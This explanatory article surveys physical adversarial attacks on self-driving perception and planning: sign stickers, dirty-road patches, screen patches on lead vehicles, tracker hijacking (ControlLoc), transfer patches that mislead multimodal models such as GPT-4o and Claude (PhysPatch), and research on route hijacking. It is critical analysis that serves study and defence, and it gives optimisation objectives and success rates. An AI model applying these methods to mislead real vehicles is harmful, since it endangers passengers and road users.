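# Physical adversarial attacks on camera-based end-to-end driving: from single failures to route hijacking

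## How does a camera-based end-to-end driving system work, and what is a physical attack on it?

In a physical adversarial attack on a self-driving car, the attacker computes an image to make the driving software respond in a way they want, then places it in the car's surroundings, perhaps on a sign or on the back of another vehicle. The attacker never touches the car, its sensors or its computer.

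Physical attacks can have very different results. In one case, a car approaches a junction where somebody has put stickers on the stop sign. The software classifies it as a yield sign, and the car rolls through. The attack is over a second or two later, whether or not anyone got hurt. In another case, a passenger is taking a driverless taxi to a hotel in an unfamiliar city when a car pulls in ahead with a screen on its back showing what looks like an advertisement. The taxi should turn left at the next junction, but it goes straight on and follows the car around two more corners. It still stops at red lights, and it drops her off at an address the other driver chose.

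Researchers have caused systems to misread stop signs in experiments, but the hijacked taxi is still a scenario. Sun, Abdo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Crash*, which also presents JackZebra, a research framework for attempting such a hijacking with a changing image on the lead vehicle. The paper has two versions with different contents, the first from February 2026 and the second online by May. The way a driving system turns camera images into wheel movements helps explain why the taxi is a much harder target than the stop sign.

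### One camera frame, from lens to wheels

An end-to-end driving system is a learned model that turns camera images and navigation input directly into a planned path or control commands. For each frame, the model receives the camera image, the car's current speed, and a target point, which is a position on the planned route. At a junction, the image shows the roads, but the passenger's destination reaches the model only through the target point, which an attack on the camera does not change.

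An encoder first condenses the image into a list of numbers, its features. A decision model combines these with the speed and the target point, and a decoder turns the result into waypoints, the predicted future positions that the car's controller steers towards. The controller is usually a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a piece of engineering far older than neural networks. It measures an error $e$, for instance the angle between where the waypoints lie and where the car is pointing, and computes a command

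$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The first term grows with the error, the second builds up while the error persists, and the third damps the response when the error is already shrinking. One such controller sets the steering, and another sets the throttle and brake. The car moves a little, the camera takes the next frame, and the whole computation runs again.

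The hijacking experiments in the later version of *Beyond Crash* use two models of this kind, with quite different architectures. SimLingo (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a vision-language-action model, a network that first learned from images and text and then learned to output driving actions as well. It builds on InternVL2-1B, a small general-purpose model that combines a 300-million-parameter vision encoder with a half-billion-parameter language model. SimLingo splits the camera image into two tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and turns each into 256 tokens, the units that a language model processes. The car's speed is included in the prompt as text. The navigation input is either the next two target points or a command such as "turn left".

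SimLingo outputs two sets of waypoints. Speed waypoints give the car's position every quarter of a second, and path waypoints give a position every metre, regardless of when the car gets there. Renz and colleagues separated the two because using only time-based waypoints led to steering problems in turns and when swerving round obstacles. Before producing the waypoints, the model by default writes a short comment on what the car should do and why.

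TCP, introduced in *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022), is older and much smaller. It is built around ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network. A recurrent decoder then outputs four waypoints half a second apart, producing them one after another and carrying a memory from each to the next. The distance between neighbouring waypoints sets the speed, so a gap of 4 metres means 8 metres per second. Their direction sets the steering through a PID controller with gains of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.3 for its three terms.

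TCP also has a second branch that predicts steering, throttle and brake directly, and Wu and colleagues' design gives that branch more weight while the car is turning. In the experimental setup for the later version, Sun and colleagues describe their TCP victim only by its waypoint decoder and PID controllers, which leaves unclear whether the direct branch was running. That would be useful to know because the attack happens largely at junctions.

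The controller can make a large difference to how well the system drives. When Renz and colleagues retrained a waypoint-only TCP on their own data, it scored 45.65 out of 100 on a standard driving benchmark. With a controller tuned to that data, it scored 63.45. A patch that moves the waypoints can change the car's driving only through the controller.

A modular system does the same job in separate stages. One component detects objects and lanes, another plans a path around them, a third follows the path, and engineers define what passes between them. Somewhere in such a system there is an explicit record such as "stop sign, 20 metres ahead", which a designer can log or compare with a map. End-to-end training replaces those hand-designed interfaces with learned features, as Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comfortably Stuck*, and this limits the build-up of errors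 from one stage to the next. The price is that there may be no intermediate record to check. An attacker gains something too. Instead of fooling a sign detector and hoping that the planner reacts as desired, he can optimise an image directly against the waypoints. (Modular systems have attackable detectors of their own, so the difference is in where the attack aims.)

### How an image can move the steering

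An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong output, or a particular output of the attacker's choosing. An adversarial patch confines the alteration to one area of the image. If $x$ is the camera image, $\delta$ the patch, and $m$ a mask that equals 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, the model receives

$$x' = x \odot (1 - m) + \delta \odot m,$$

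where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Everything outside the patch stays the same.

A toy model shows why the content of the patch matters so much. Suppose the image has six pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the steering angle in degrees is a weighted sum, with positive values to the right:

$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 10x_3 - 8x_4 + 3x_5 - 2x_6.$$

For an ordinary view of the road, such as $x = (0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.8,\ 0.4)$, the steering angle is 1.2 degrees, which is almost straight. Now suppose the attacker controls only pixels 3 and 4.

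| Patch | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2° right |
| Plain white | 1 | 1 | 2.2° right |
| Optimised for right | 1 | 0 | 10.2° right |
| Optimised for left | 0 | 1 | 7.8° left |

A white card over the same two pixels barely changes the steering, because its two effects nearly cancel. The optimised patch sets the brightness of each pixel so that both turn the steering in the same direction. The attacker can also choose an intermediate angle. For example, brightnesses of 0.58 and 0 steer the car exactly 6 degrees to the right, and so do 0.9 and 0.4. Because many different images produce the same steering, the attacker can choose a patch that also meets other requirements.

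For small changes to an image, a real network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels. The weights are given by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. The attacker computes the gradient, changes the patch slightly in the direction that moves the output toward the attack's goal, and repeats.

The large number of inputs also helps the attacker. SimLingo's two tiles hold about 1.2 million colour values. In a linear model with that many inputs and weights of 0.001 degrees each, changing every value by 0.01 would shift the steering by 12 degrees if all the changes pushed it in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by about a hundredth of a degree. This is why a model can steer almost normally despite camera noise and still fail on an alteration that no human would notice.

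A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera, whereas a digital attack edits the pixel values after the camera has recorded them. A physical attacker can't change everything in view, such as the sky, so he controls only a patch of the image. That patch shrinks with distance. In the later version of *Beyond Crash*, the victim's camera image is 1920 pixels wide and covers 110 degrees, and the lead vehicle drives about 12 metres ahead. At that distance, a screen 1.5 metres wide would span about 84 pixels of the image's width, and at 24 metres only 42. Glare, viewing angle and the range of colours a screen can show alter the patch further, so an image that works as a file may have no effect on the road.

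The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much. With white-box access, he has the victim's model, including its trained weights, and can compute gradients on it. With gray-box access, he knows only part of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights, and has to compute gradients on the closest copy he can get. With black-box access, he knows nothing about the model's internals, and a common approach is to optimise the patch on another model and hope it also works on the victim's. In the toy example, suppose his substitute model gives pixel 3 a weight of 9 and pixel 4 a weight of −7. These values are wrong but have the correct signs, so he still chooses white and black, and the real car still turns by 10.2 degrees. If the substitute has the wrong sign for pixel 4, he chooses white for both pixels, and the car turns by 2.2 degrees.

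The February version of *Beyond Crash* assumes an attacker who can infer the driving model's main properties from the car's make and public information. This gives him practical knowledge of the model's architecture but not its trained weights, which he would need to compute its gradient.

### Why one wrong frame seldom changes the route

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, has 2.9 metres between its axles, and processes 20 frames per second. An attack succeeds on a single frame and turns the front wheels 10 degrees to the right. Even if the wheels respond instantly, the car turns by less than 2 degrees and moves sideways by under a centimetre within that frame. When the camera captures the next frame, which is free of the patch, the car is pointing slightly off its lane, and the model produces waypoints that lead back. If the same steering lasts a full second, the car turns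 by about 35 degrees and moves sideways by 3 metres, most of the width of a lane.

The car drives in a closed loop, because each action changes what the camera records next, and the next action depends on that image. Later actions tend to correct an intermittent error, but repeated errors in the same direction accumulate and move the car to positions where every later image differs from what it would have been. A single bad output can therefore be enough to make the car miss a stop sign, since the time to brake is short, but it has almost no effect on where the car ends up.

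The navigation input also makes hijacking harder, because the target point stays on the original route. How much harder depends on the model. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given target points learned to follow them as a shortcut for steering. Renz and colleagues found that SimLingo drives about equally well with either kind of navigation input (85.07 against 86.08 on the same benchmark) and concluded that it doesn't need the shortcut. Neither result measures what happens when the camera image and the target point conflict, as they do in a hijacking.

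All this affects how to test an attack. An open-loop test feeds the model recorded frames and compares its outputs with what an expert driver did. It is easy to run and repeat, but the model's outputs have no effect on the next frame. Such tests can mislead even for ordinary driving. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how they drive. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), the comparison covered 45 models, and mean squared error correlated only weakly with closed-loop success (r = 0.39). Some other error measures had correlations above 0.6.

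*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven newer methods and found no significant relation between how far their planned paths strayed from the expert's and how well they drove. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs of figures it prints give about −0.14. The method with the smallest deviation, UniAD, had the second-worst driving score. A different open-loop score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress, predicted driving performance much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight methods. This suggests that open-loop tests can help rank methods under normal conditions, but eight methods is a small sample and none of them was under attack.

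An open-loop test of an attack checks whether a patch shifts the waypoints on a stored image. This is a necessary first check, but it takes a closed-loop test to show whether the patch changes where the car ends up. Researchers mostly run closed-loop tests in simulation because testing on a public road would be dangerous.

### CARLA and Bench2Drive

The usual simulator is CARLA, an open-source program that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced in *CARLA*, where they compared one modular driving system with two end-to-end ones. Its server renders the town and computes the physics, while its client controls the vehicles and the weather (*CARJAN*, 2025). CARLA renders what the camera would record, the driving model and its controller return steering and throttle, and CARLA moves the car and renders the next view. A researcher can therefore put a patch on a simulated vehicle and watch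 the effects accumulate, though glare and screen colours are only as realistic as the rendering. JackZebra's simulated experiments use CARLA version 0.9.15.

Bench2Drive is a set of driving tasks inside CARLA. It has 220 routes, which *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) divides into 44 interactive scenarios with five routes each. A scenario might be a merge into moving traffic, or a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. *iPad* (2025) says each route is about 150 metres long, which takes well under a minute at city speeds. The official CARLA leaderboard uses routes of 7 to 10 kilometres, according to *AdaWM* (2025). Short routes make it easier to isolate one driving skill, but they are a limited test of how a system would handle a trip across a city.

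The main measure, the driving score, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle (a factor of 0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. The success rate is the percentage of routes completed without any infraction. In Renz and colleagues' comparison, SimLingo has a driving score of 85.07 and a success rate of 67.27%, while the original TCP has 40.70 and 15.00%. SimLingo is no longer the best method, since Wang and colleagues list three with higher driving scores, up to 89.15, but it is still a strong driver on this benchmark, and TCP is a weak one. Even SimLingo fails about a third of the routes without an attack, so an experiment needs unattacked runs for comparison, because an attack may not have caused a crash or wrong turn that happens during it.

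These scores measure how well a car follows its own route, so they are poorly suited to measuring a hijack. Under the CARLA leaderboard's rules, which Renz and colleagues describe, a run ends as soon as the car is more than 30 metres off course, so a perfectly executed hijack would be recorded as an early stop. Researchers studying hijacking must also measure whether the car reached the attacker's destination and how much of the attacker's route it followed.

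Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes ignores the steering implied by the model's waypoints and steers towards the target point instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off, UniAD's driving score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of another model, VAD, hardly changed. Such a controller would be an obstacle for a hijacker, because it would keep turning the car back towards its proper route even if the patch succeeded in changing the waypoints. The test did not include SimLingo or TCP. SimLingo, as Renz and colleagues describe it, steers by its own path waypoints.

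## How do attacks that aim at a single failure work?

A single-failure attack succeeds once it causes one error, such as a missed stop sign, a lane departure or a collision. In the later version of *Beyond Crash*, Sun and colleagues put all the earlier attacks they review in this category. Some of these attacks change how the software reads a sign, others change where it places the lane lines or the car ahead, and some recent ones change which path it picks. Depending on the attack, the attacker must control what the camera sees for anywhere from a single frame to about a second.

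### Stickers on a sign and dirt on a road

A sign classifier receives a picture of a road sign and gives a probability for each type of sign. The attacker picks a wrong type, such as "yield", and adjusts a pattern of stickers until the classifier rates that type as the most likely. Eykholt and colleagues published the best-known example in 2018, and Sun and colleagues cite it as a case of a stop sign being mistaken for a yield sign. The mistake doesn't have to last long. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 17 metres to stop if it brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared. If the software still hasn't recognised the sign at that distance, the car has to brake hard, and some ten metres later it can't stop in time.

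Another target is automated lane centering, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane while a human driver supervises. A model detects the lane lines in the camera image, and the system steers between them. In *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) extended their earlier attack on such systems, the Dirty Road Patch. The patch is a large sheet laid on the road, with an optimised pattern that looks like dirt and white stains. The pattern makes the model misplace the lane lines, and the car follows them out of its lane. A patch 5.4 metres wide and 36 metres long succeeded in every test scenario after 0.89 seconds, while an average driver takes about 2.5 seconds to react to a road hazard.

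Sato and colleagues tested the attack's effect on a real car by installing Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, on a 2019 Toyota Camry. They drove it at about 28 miles per hour along a dead-end road with cardboard boxes beside the lane. Instead of putting a patch on the road, they fed the software faulty lane-detection output from a simulated attack. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it. The researchers had tested the effect of a printed patch on lane detection only in miniature. The road test therefore shows how the car behaves once its lane detection has failed, but not how often a full-size patch would make it fail.

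The car's other safety features didn't help. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same lane-detection model. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never came on.

Human supervision may not help much either, because a driver who sees a stained piece of road has no obvious reason to take over. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people with driving experience images from the driver's seat and asked whether they would take over. Even with the most visible of three patterns, fewer than 20% would have done so 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded. With the two subtler patterns, the share was about the same as for a plain road patch. The exact percentages are not reliable, since participants were looking at still images on a screen and the researchers had excluded anyone who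 wanted to take over when there was no patch.

### Moving the patch onto a vehicle

A 36-metre patch on a road can affect only cars on that road, and a car travelling at 28 miles per hour crosses it in about three seconds. A patch on the back of another vehicle stays in view for as long as the victim follows. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Remote Adversarial Attack on Automated Lane Centering*, demonstrated this in CARLA with a patch on the back of a van followed by a car running Openpilot. The attack works because the model uses a large part of the image to predict the car's path, so a pattern on the van can influence its prediction of where the lane goes. With full knowledge of the model, Cao and colleagues optimised the patch to bend the predicted path into the next lane, using many distances and viewing angles at once so that the patch would keep working from frame to frame.

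This setup is close to JackZebra's, except that the image is fixed and the attack ends when the victim leaves its lane. The short demonstration paper claims high success rates but gives no figures.

Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced the printed patch with a screen. They used two small robot cars at a model intersection. One carried a seven-inch screen on its side, and the other used an object detector to read the traffic signs. The aim was to make the detector report a stop sign where there was really a go-straight, turn or pedestrian sign, so that the car with the screen could cross first. The patch never touches the sign. It appears elsewhere in the same image, and the objective is

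$$\mathcal{O}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{\text{target}} \cdot p_{\text{obj}} \cdot \text{IoU}(b_{\text{target}},\, b_{\text{orig}})\,\right].$$

Here $p_{\text{target}}$ is the detector's probability that a box contains a stop sign, and $p_{\text{obj}}$ is its probability that the box contains any object. The last factor, intersection over union (IoU), measures how well the false stop sign lines up with the real sign. It is the area that their two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Chahe and colleagues included it because a car may check its camera against lidar, a laser sensor that measures where objects are. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a false stop sign that has an IoU of 0.9 with the real sign scores 0.65. The same false sign in the wrong place, with an IoU of 0.1, scores 0.07.

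The researchers optimised separate patches for short, medium and long distances, and the screen switched between them as the cars moved. They tested about 1,000 frames for each type of sign. The switching patches produced a false stop sign in 39.9% of frames for the go-straight sign, 27.4% for the turn sign and 18.0% for the pedestrian sign. A single fixed image on the same screen produced one in 30.0%, 22.1% and 15.2%. Printed patches never exceeded 3.0%, and there were no false stop signs without a patch. Most of the gain over printed patches therefore came from using a screen, and switching images added 3 to 10 percentage points.

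All of these rates are measured per frame, not per stop. A self-driving car that brakes the first time it detects a stop sign would be easy to fool at a 40% rate, but one that waits for several consistent detections would be much harder to fool.

### How a few frames can mislead a tracker for seconds

Most modular driving software uses a multi-object tracker, which links the detector's boxes from frame to frame and estimates how fast each object is moving. The tracker starts a track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames, and drops a track only after the object has been missing for $R$ frames. According to *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an attack on the detector alone would need to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have much effect.

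The ControlLoc attack needs about three frames because it exploits the tracker's rules. A screen on the back of a vehicle makes the detector lose the true box around that vehicle and report a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker accepts the false box as the same vehicle if it overlaps the previous box enough. When a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by $d$ pixels, the overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is $(100-d)/(100+d)$, so a tracker that requires an IoU of at least one third would accept a jump of up to 50 pixels. The tracker then treats the jump as real motion and estimates a sideways speed for the vehicle.

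For the next few frames, the screen hides the vehicle from the detector. The tracker has no new detection to match, so it keeps moving the track in the false direction. When the detector finds the vehicle again, the true box no longer overlaps the track. The false track can last up to $R$ frames, and the tracker needs $H$ frames to start a new track for the real vehicle. If $R$ is 60 and the camera records 30 frames per second, the false track can last two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

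Ma and colleagues used this to cause two kinds of failure. In a "move-out" attack, the vehicle ahead seems to leave the lane and the victim drives into it. In a "move-in" attack, a vehicle parked at the roadside seems to enter the lane and the victim brakes unnecessarily. Both attacks need a patch that removes one box and places another precisely, and these goals interfere with each other during optimisation. When they added the two losses together, every weighting they tried failed, so they optimised one loss at a time. The optimiser first works on the detector's confidence scores until only the false box is left, then adjusts that box's position and shape.

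The attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases and took 2.8 frames on average, across four detectors and four trackers on clips from two driving datasets. Success means that the tracker can no longer match the vehicle to any existing track when the attack ends.

For the outdoor test, Ma and colleagues put a 32-inch monitor on the back of a real car and filmed it while driving towards it. They varied the lateral position, the light and the background, and ran the detector and tracker from Baidu's Apollo driving software on the recordings. The average success rate was 79%, with 87% on a cloudy day, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night. This is strong evidence that the patch still works in real light and through a real camera. Since the software only processed recordings, the test doesn't show how a car would have reacted.

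The researchers tested that last part in a simulator by injecting the false motion they had measured outdoors into Apollo, without rendering the patch itself. The paper's evaluation section reports a collision or needless emergency stop in 77.5% of runs, but its abstract reports 72.5% for collisions and 96.3% for emergency stops, which average 84.4%. Some attacks did poorly at 10 km/h, since a slow car may not reach the vehicle ahead before the false track expires.

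### Patches against multimodal language models

An end-to-end system has no separate tracker to fool. Some newer ones, such as SimLingo, build on a general model of images and text. Guo, Jia and colleagues (*PhysPatch*, 2025) tested how easily a patch can mislead such models. They had no access to the models' internals, so they optimised the patches on three versions of CLIP, an openly available network that turns images into features. The optimiser made the features of the patched road scene resemble those of a picture of a stop sign. Each patch covered about 1% of the image.

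Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 992 single frames from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. They asked each model which object was most likely to affect the car's next decision, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer matched the false stop sign. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of frames against GPT-4o, 26.1% against GPT-4.1 and 14.5% against Claude Sonnet 4. Two older patch methods stayed below 2% on all three. Newer models have since replaced all three models, but the result shows that a small patch can transfer to a model its designer never had access to.

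These results are far from showing that the attack would work on a moving car. The attack takes about two and a half minutes to compute a new patch for each image, and a car at 10 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. The patch also changes the original colours by at most 6% of their range, a difference that a printer and a camera could easily distort. Guo and colleagues tested printed patches in ten real scenes and show a successful case. But they deliberately left out models trained for driving, and an attack that makes a model describe a scene wrongly does not necessarily make a car move wrongly.

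### DERAIL and the choice between candidate paths

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked the car's movement directly in *Off the Rails*. Their framework, DERAIL, targets planners that use the camera images to score each path in a fixed list of candidates. The car then follows the highest-scoring path. One of the four planners they tested, GTRS-Dense, chooses among 16,384 candidates.

With so many candidates, a safe path and an unsafe one can have nearly equal scores. Suppose the safe path scores 5.0 and the unsafe one 4.8. If a patch lowers the first score by 0.11 and raises the second by 0.11, the car's plan switches to the unsafe path. More generally, if a disturbance can change each score by at most $c$, the plan cannot switch unless $2c$ is larger than the gap between the two scores. Bouzidi and colleagues present a theorem that a disturbance of that size is also enough to cause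 the switch, but this doesn't follow, because $c$ is only an upper limit and the disturbance may change the scores in a harmless way. Evidence that these planners are vulnerable therefore has to come from the experiments.

A sudden jump between paths has no useful gradient. During optimisation, DERAIL therefore replaces the winning path with an average of all candidates, in which higher scores get more weight. It then maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

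$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aggr}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t - \gamma\sum_t |y_t|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t |y_t| + \mu\,\max_t |y_t|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{brake}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \Delta_t + \lambda\sum_t(\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1})^2$$

Here $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the forward and sideways positions of waypoint $t$, and $\Delta_t$ is the distance from one waypoint to the next. The first term rewards driving fast and straight regardless of traffic, the second rewards drifting to either side, and the third rewards slow, jerky driving. These goals partly conflict. In one comparison, for example, removing the braking term raised the collision rate for a planner called GTRS-DP from 66.5% to 70.9%.

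Bouzidi and colleagues first changed the pixels of the front camera image digitally, by up to 3% of their range and separately for each frame. This raised the four planners' collision rates from 1–11% to 26–51%. The choice of objective mattered a great deal, even with the same model and pixel limit. An older attack, which maximises the planner's own training loss, led to collisions in 21.0% of cases on DiffusionDrive, another of the planners, compared with 38.4% for DERAIL. In two sample drives, DERAIL's gradient pointed partly in the direction in pixel space that most increases the risk of a collision (with a cosine similarity of 0.35 and 0.50), while the older attack's gradient was unrelated to that direction.

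The more realistic test used a universal patch, a single image that has to work in every frame. Bouzidi and colleagues pasted it digitally onto nearby vehicles, covering half of the box around each vehicle. They tested it on one log (a recording of one drive) and then across all the logs in their test set. For comparison, they tried a patch with a random pattern. The table gives the collision rates in percent.

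| Planner | One log: no patch | One log: random | One log: DERAIL | All logs: no patch | All logs: random | All logs: DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The DERAIL patch raises the collision rate by an average of 17 percentage points on the single log, but by less than 6 points across all logs. DiffusionDrive accounts for more than half of the increase across all logs. The single log is also a very small sample, possibly as few as 12 scenes, since all its rates are multiples of one twelfth. If there were 12 scenes, GTRS-Dense went from one collision to four.

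The paper's main measure, the attack success rate, makes the patch look much stronger than the collision rates do. On the single log, the success rate is 100% for all four planners, but the random patch also scores 100% on two of them, including GTRS-Aug, whose collision rate it didn't change. Across all logs, the random patch's success rate is 42% to 55%, compared with 51% to 69% for the DERAIL patch. All of these percentages are multiples of 1/67, which suggests that the measure counts the logs in which the planner's score fell, however slightly. The collision rates are a better guide, and they show a real effect on DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug and a small one on the other two planners.

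These results also come from a fairly forgiving test, in which the attacker has the planner's weights and the patch is never printed or filmed. The benchmark, NAVSIM, is also open-loop, meaning that it scores the proposed paths against recorded traffic that doesn't respond to the car.

### Why an optimiser that seeks one error loses control of the car

Ma and colleagues use "hijacking" to mean taking over a tracker, and the subtitle of *Off the Rails* uses it to mean taking over a scoring step. Neither attack sends the car to a place the attacker has chosen. The last row of the table shows how much more a route hijacking has to achieve.

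| Attack | Objective | Time scale | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | Wrong type of sign gets the highest probability | Until the car is too close to stop | Sign misread |
| Dirty Road Patch (Sato and colleagues) | Lane lines in the wrong place | About 1 second | Car leaves its lane |
| Patch on a van (Cao and colleagues) | Predicted path bends into the next lane | Until the car crosses the line | Car leaves its lane |
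| Screen near a sign (Chahe and colleagues) | Confident stop-sign box over another sign | Single frames | Share of frames with a false stop sign |
| ControlLoc (Ma and colleagues) | True box gone, false box to one side | About 3 frames, with effects that outlast them | Tracker loses the vehicle |
| PhysPatch (Guo and colleagues) | Image features resemble a stop sign | One frame | Model describes a stop sign |
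| DERAIL (Bouzidi and colleagues) | Path that is reckless, off-centre or jerky | One planned path | Lower safety score, more collisions |
| Route hijacking (Sun and colleagues) | Chosen steering direction at each stage of the route | Whole trip | Car reaches the attacker's destination |

An optimiser improves only what its objective measures. In a single-failure attack, the objective might be the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane during the next second. Anything that happens later doesn't affect the objective, so the gradient contains no information about it. Two patches that push the car equally far out of its lane score the same, even if one leaves the car in a ditch and the other on a side road. If steering harder pushes the car further, optimisation will favour patches that cause harder steering.

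That tends to destroy the attacker's own influence over the car. In the earlier example, one second of wrong steering to the right left the car 3 metres to the side and pointing 35 degrees away from the road. If the lead vehicle started 12 metres ahead and drove straight on, its screen is now about 48 degrees to the left of where the car is pointing. The camera in the JackZebra experiments covers 55 degrees on each side, so the screen has moved close to the edge of the image, and a little more steering would take it out of view. This doesn't matter if the attacker only wants the car to leave its lane, but a hijacker has to keep influencing the car for the rest of the route.

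Another problem is that DERAIL's boundary term doesn't distinguish left from right. It uses the absolute value $|y_t|$, so drifting 2 metres either way earns the same reward. This suits an attacker who only wants the car off the road, but a hijacker at a junction needs the car to go to one particular side.

The attacker also needs the attack to work at every junction. If each of six turns succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole route succeeds only 53% of the time. Sun and colleagues point out in the later version that a victim that escapes the influence may return to its own route, lose contact with the lead vehicle or end up in an unsafe state.

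Patches can also achieve a gentler goal with the same gradient methods if the attacker measures the distance from a chosen path instead of the size of an error. Researchers had tried something closer to this with painted lines and billboards. To get exactly 6 degrees in the six-pixel example, rather than the sharpest possible turn, the attacker has to penalise steering too far as much as not steering far enough.

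## Had anyone steered a vehicle along a chosen path before?

Before JackZebra, researchers had already steered game-playing programs, simulated cars, a drone and human drivers toward places an attacker had picked, beginning in 2017. In the later version of *Beyond Crash*, Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that existing attacks all aim at immediate failures such as crashes. They also make a narrower claim, that JackZebra is the first long-term hijacking attack that works through a car's camera and comes from another vehicle. None of the earlier work described here contradicts that claim.

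In JackZebra, the attacker chooses the destination, controls several decisions in a row, reacts to what the victim does, travels with it, and keeps its driving looking normal. Earlier camera-based attacks had some of these five features. A 2018 attack had all five, but it worked through GPS and targeted human drivers.

### Choosing a destination instead of an error

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked programs that had learned to play Atari video games. Attackers usually try only to lower such a program's score. In the "enchanting attack", the attacker instead picks a future state of the game, such as Ms. Pac-Man in a particular corner, and tries to make the program choose moves that lead there.

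The attacker first plans as if he were choosing the moves himself. A separate model predicts the screen after any sequence of moves. A search samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the desired screen, and samples new ones that resemble them. The attacker then alters the current screen image just enough to make the program play the first move of the best plan. After that move he plans again from the new screen, so a single failed step doesn't ruin the attack.

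For targets fewer than 40 moves away, the attack worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where random enemies make the future harder to predict. Lin and colleagues don't report how often an unattacked program ends up equally close to the target, which would be useful to know because a game screen may not change much in a few moves.

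This attack is digital, so the attacker needs access to the program's input. The survey *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) classes it as a man-in-the-middle attack. A physical attacker on a road has to put something in the scene that keeps working as the car drives towards it.

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, attacked driving models with black lines on the road, which look much like skid marks. The main target was a network that had learned to imitate human drivers in CARLA. Its inputs were the camera image, the car's speed and a command to turn left, turn right, go straight or follow the lane.

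They began with crashes and compared three ways to score a pattern of lines. If $\theta_i$ is the steering angle in frame $i$, with positive values to the right, the steering sum for a crash to the right is

$$\max_{l,\delta}\ \sum_i \theta_i,$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern and $l$ its position on the road. For a crash to the left, the attacker minimises the same sum. Path deviation compares the car's positions $\vec{p}_\delta$ with those on the unmarked road:

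$$\max_{l,\delta}\ \lVert \vec{p}_\delta - \vec{p}_{\text{baseline}} \rVert_2.$$

The absolute steering difference does the same for the steering angles, frame by frame.

The steering sum can miss a successful attack. Suppose the lines make a car on a straight road steer 8 degrees left for five frames, and the network then steers 8 degrees right for five frames to straighten out. The car has moved sideways, but the sum is zero, the same as for a car that ignored the lines, while the absolute difference is 80 degrees. In 600 search runs on a straight road, the car left its lane in 1% of runs with the steering sum, 76% with path deviation and 77% with the absolute difference.

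Path deviation has its own weakness, because a car that speeds up in its lane also moves away from where it would have been. Boloor and colleagues saw an attacked car speed up on a left-hand bend, where path deviation also did worst. It made the car leave the lane in 35% of runs, compared with 82% for the steering sum and nearly 100% for the absolute difference.

The researchers couldn't compute a gradient for any of these scores, because each score depends on a whole simulated drive. They used Bayesian optimisation, which needs only the results of the drives. After 400 random patterns, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the score $f(\delta)$ of each untried pattern and how uncertain that prediction is. The search then picks the pattern with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far:

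$$u(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ f(\delta) - y_{\max})\right].$$

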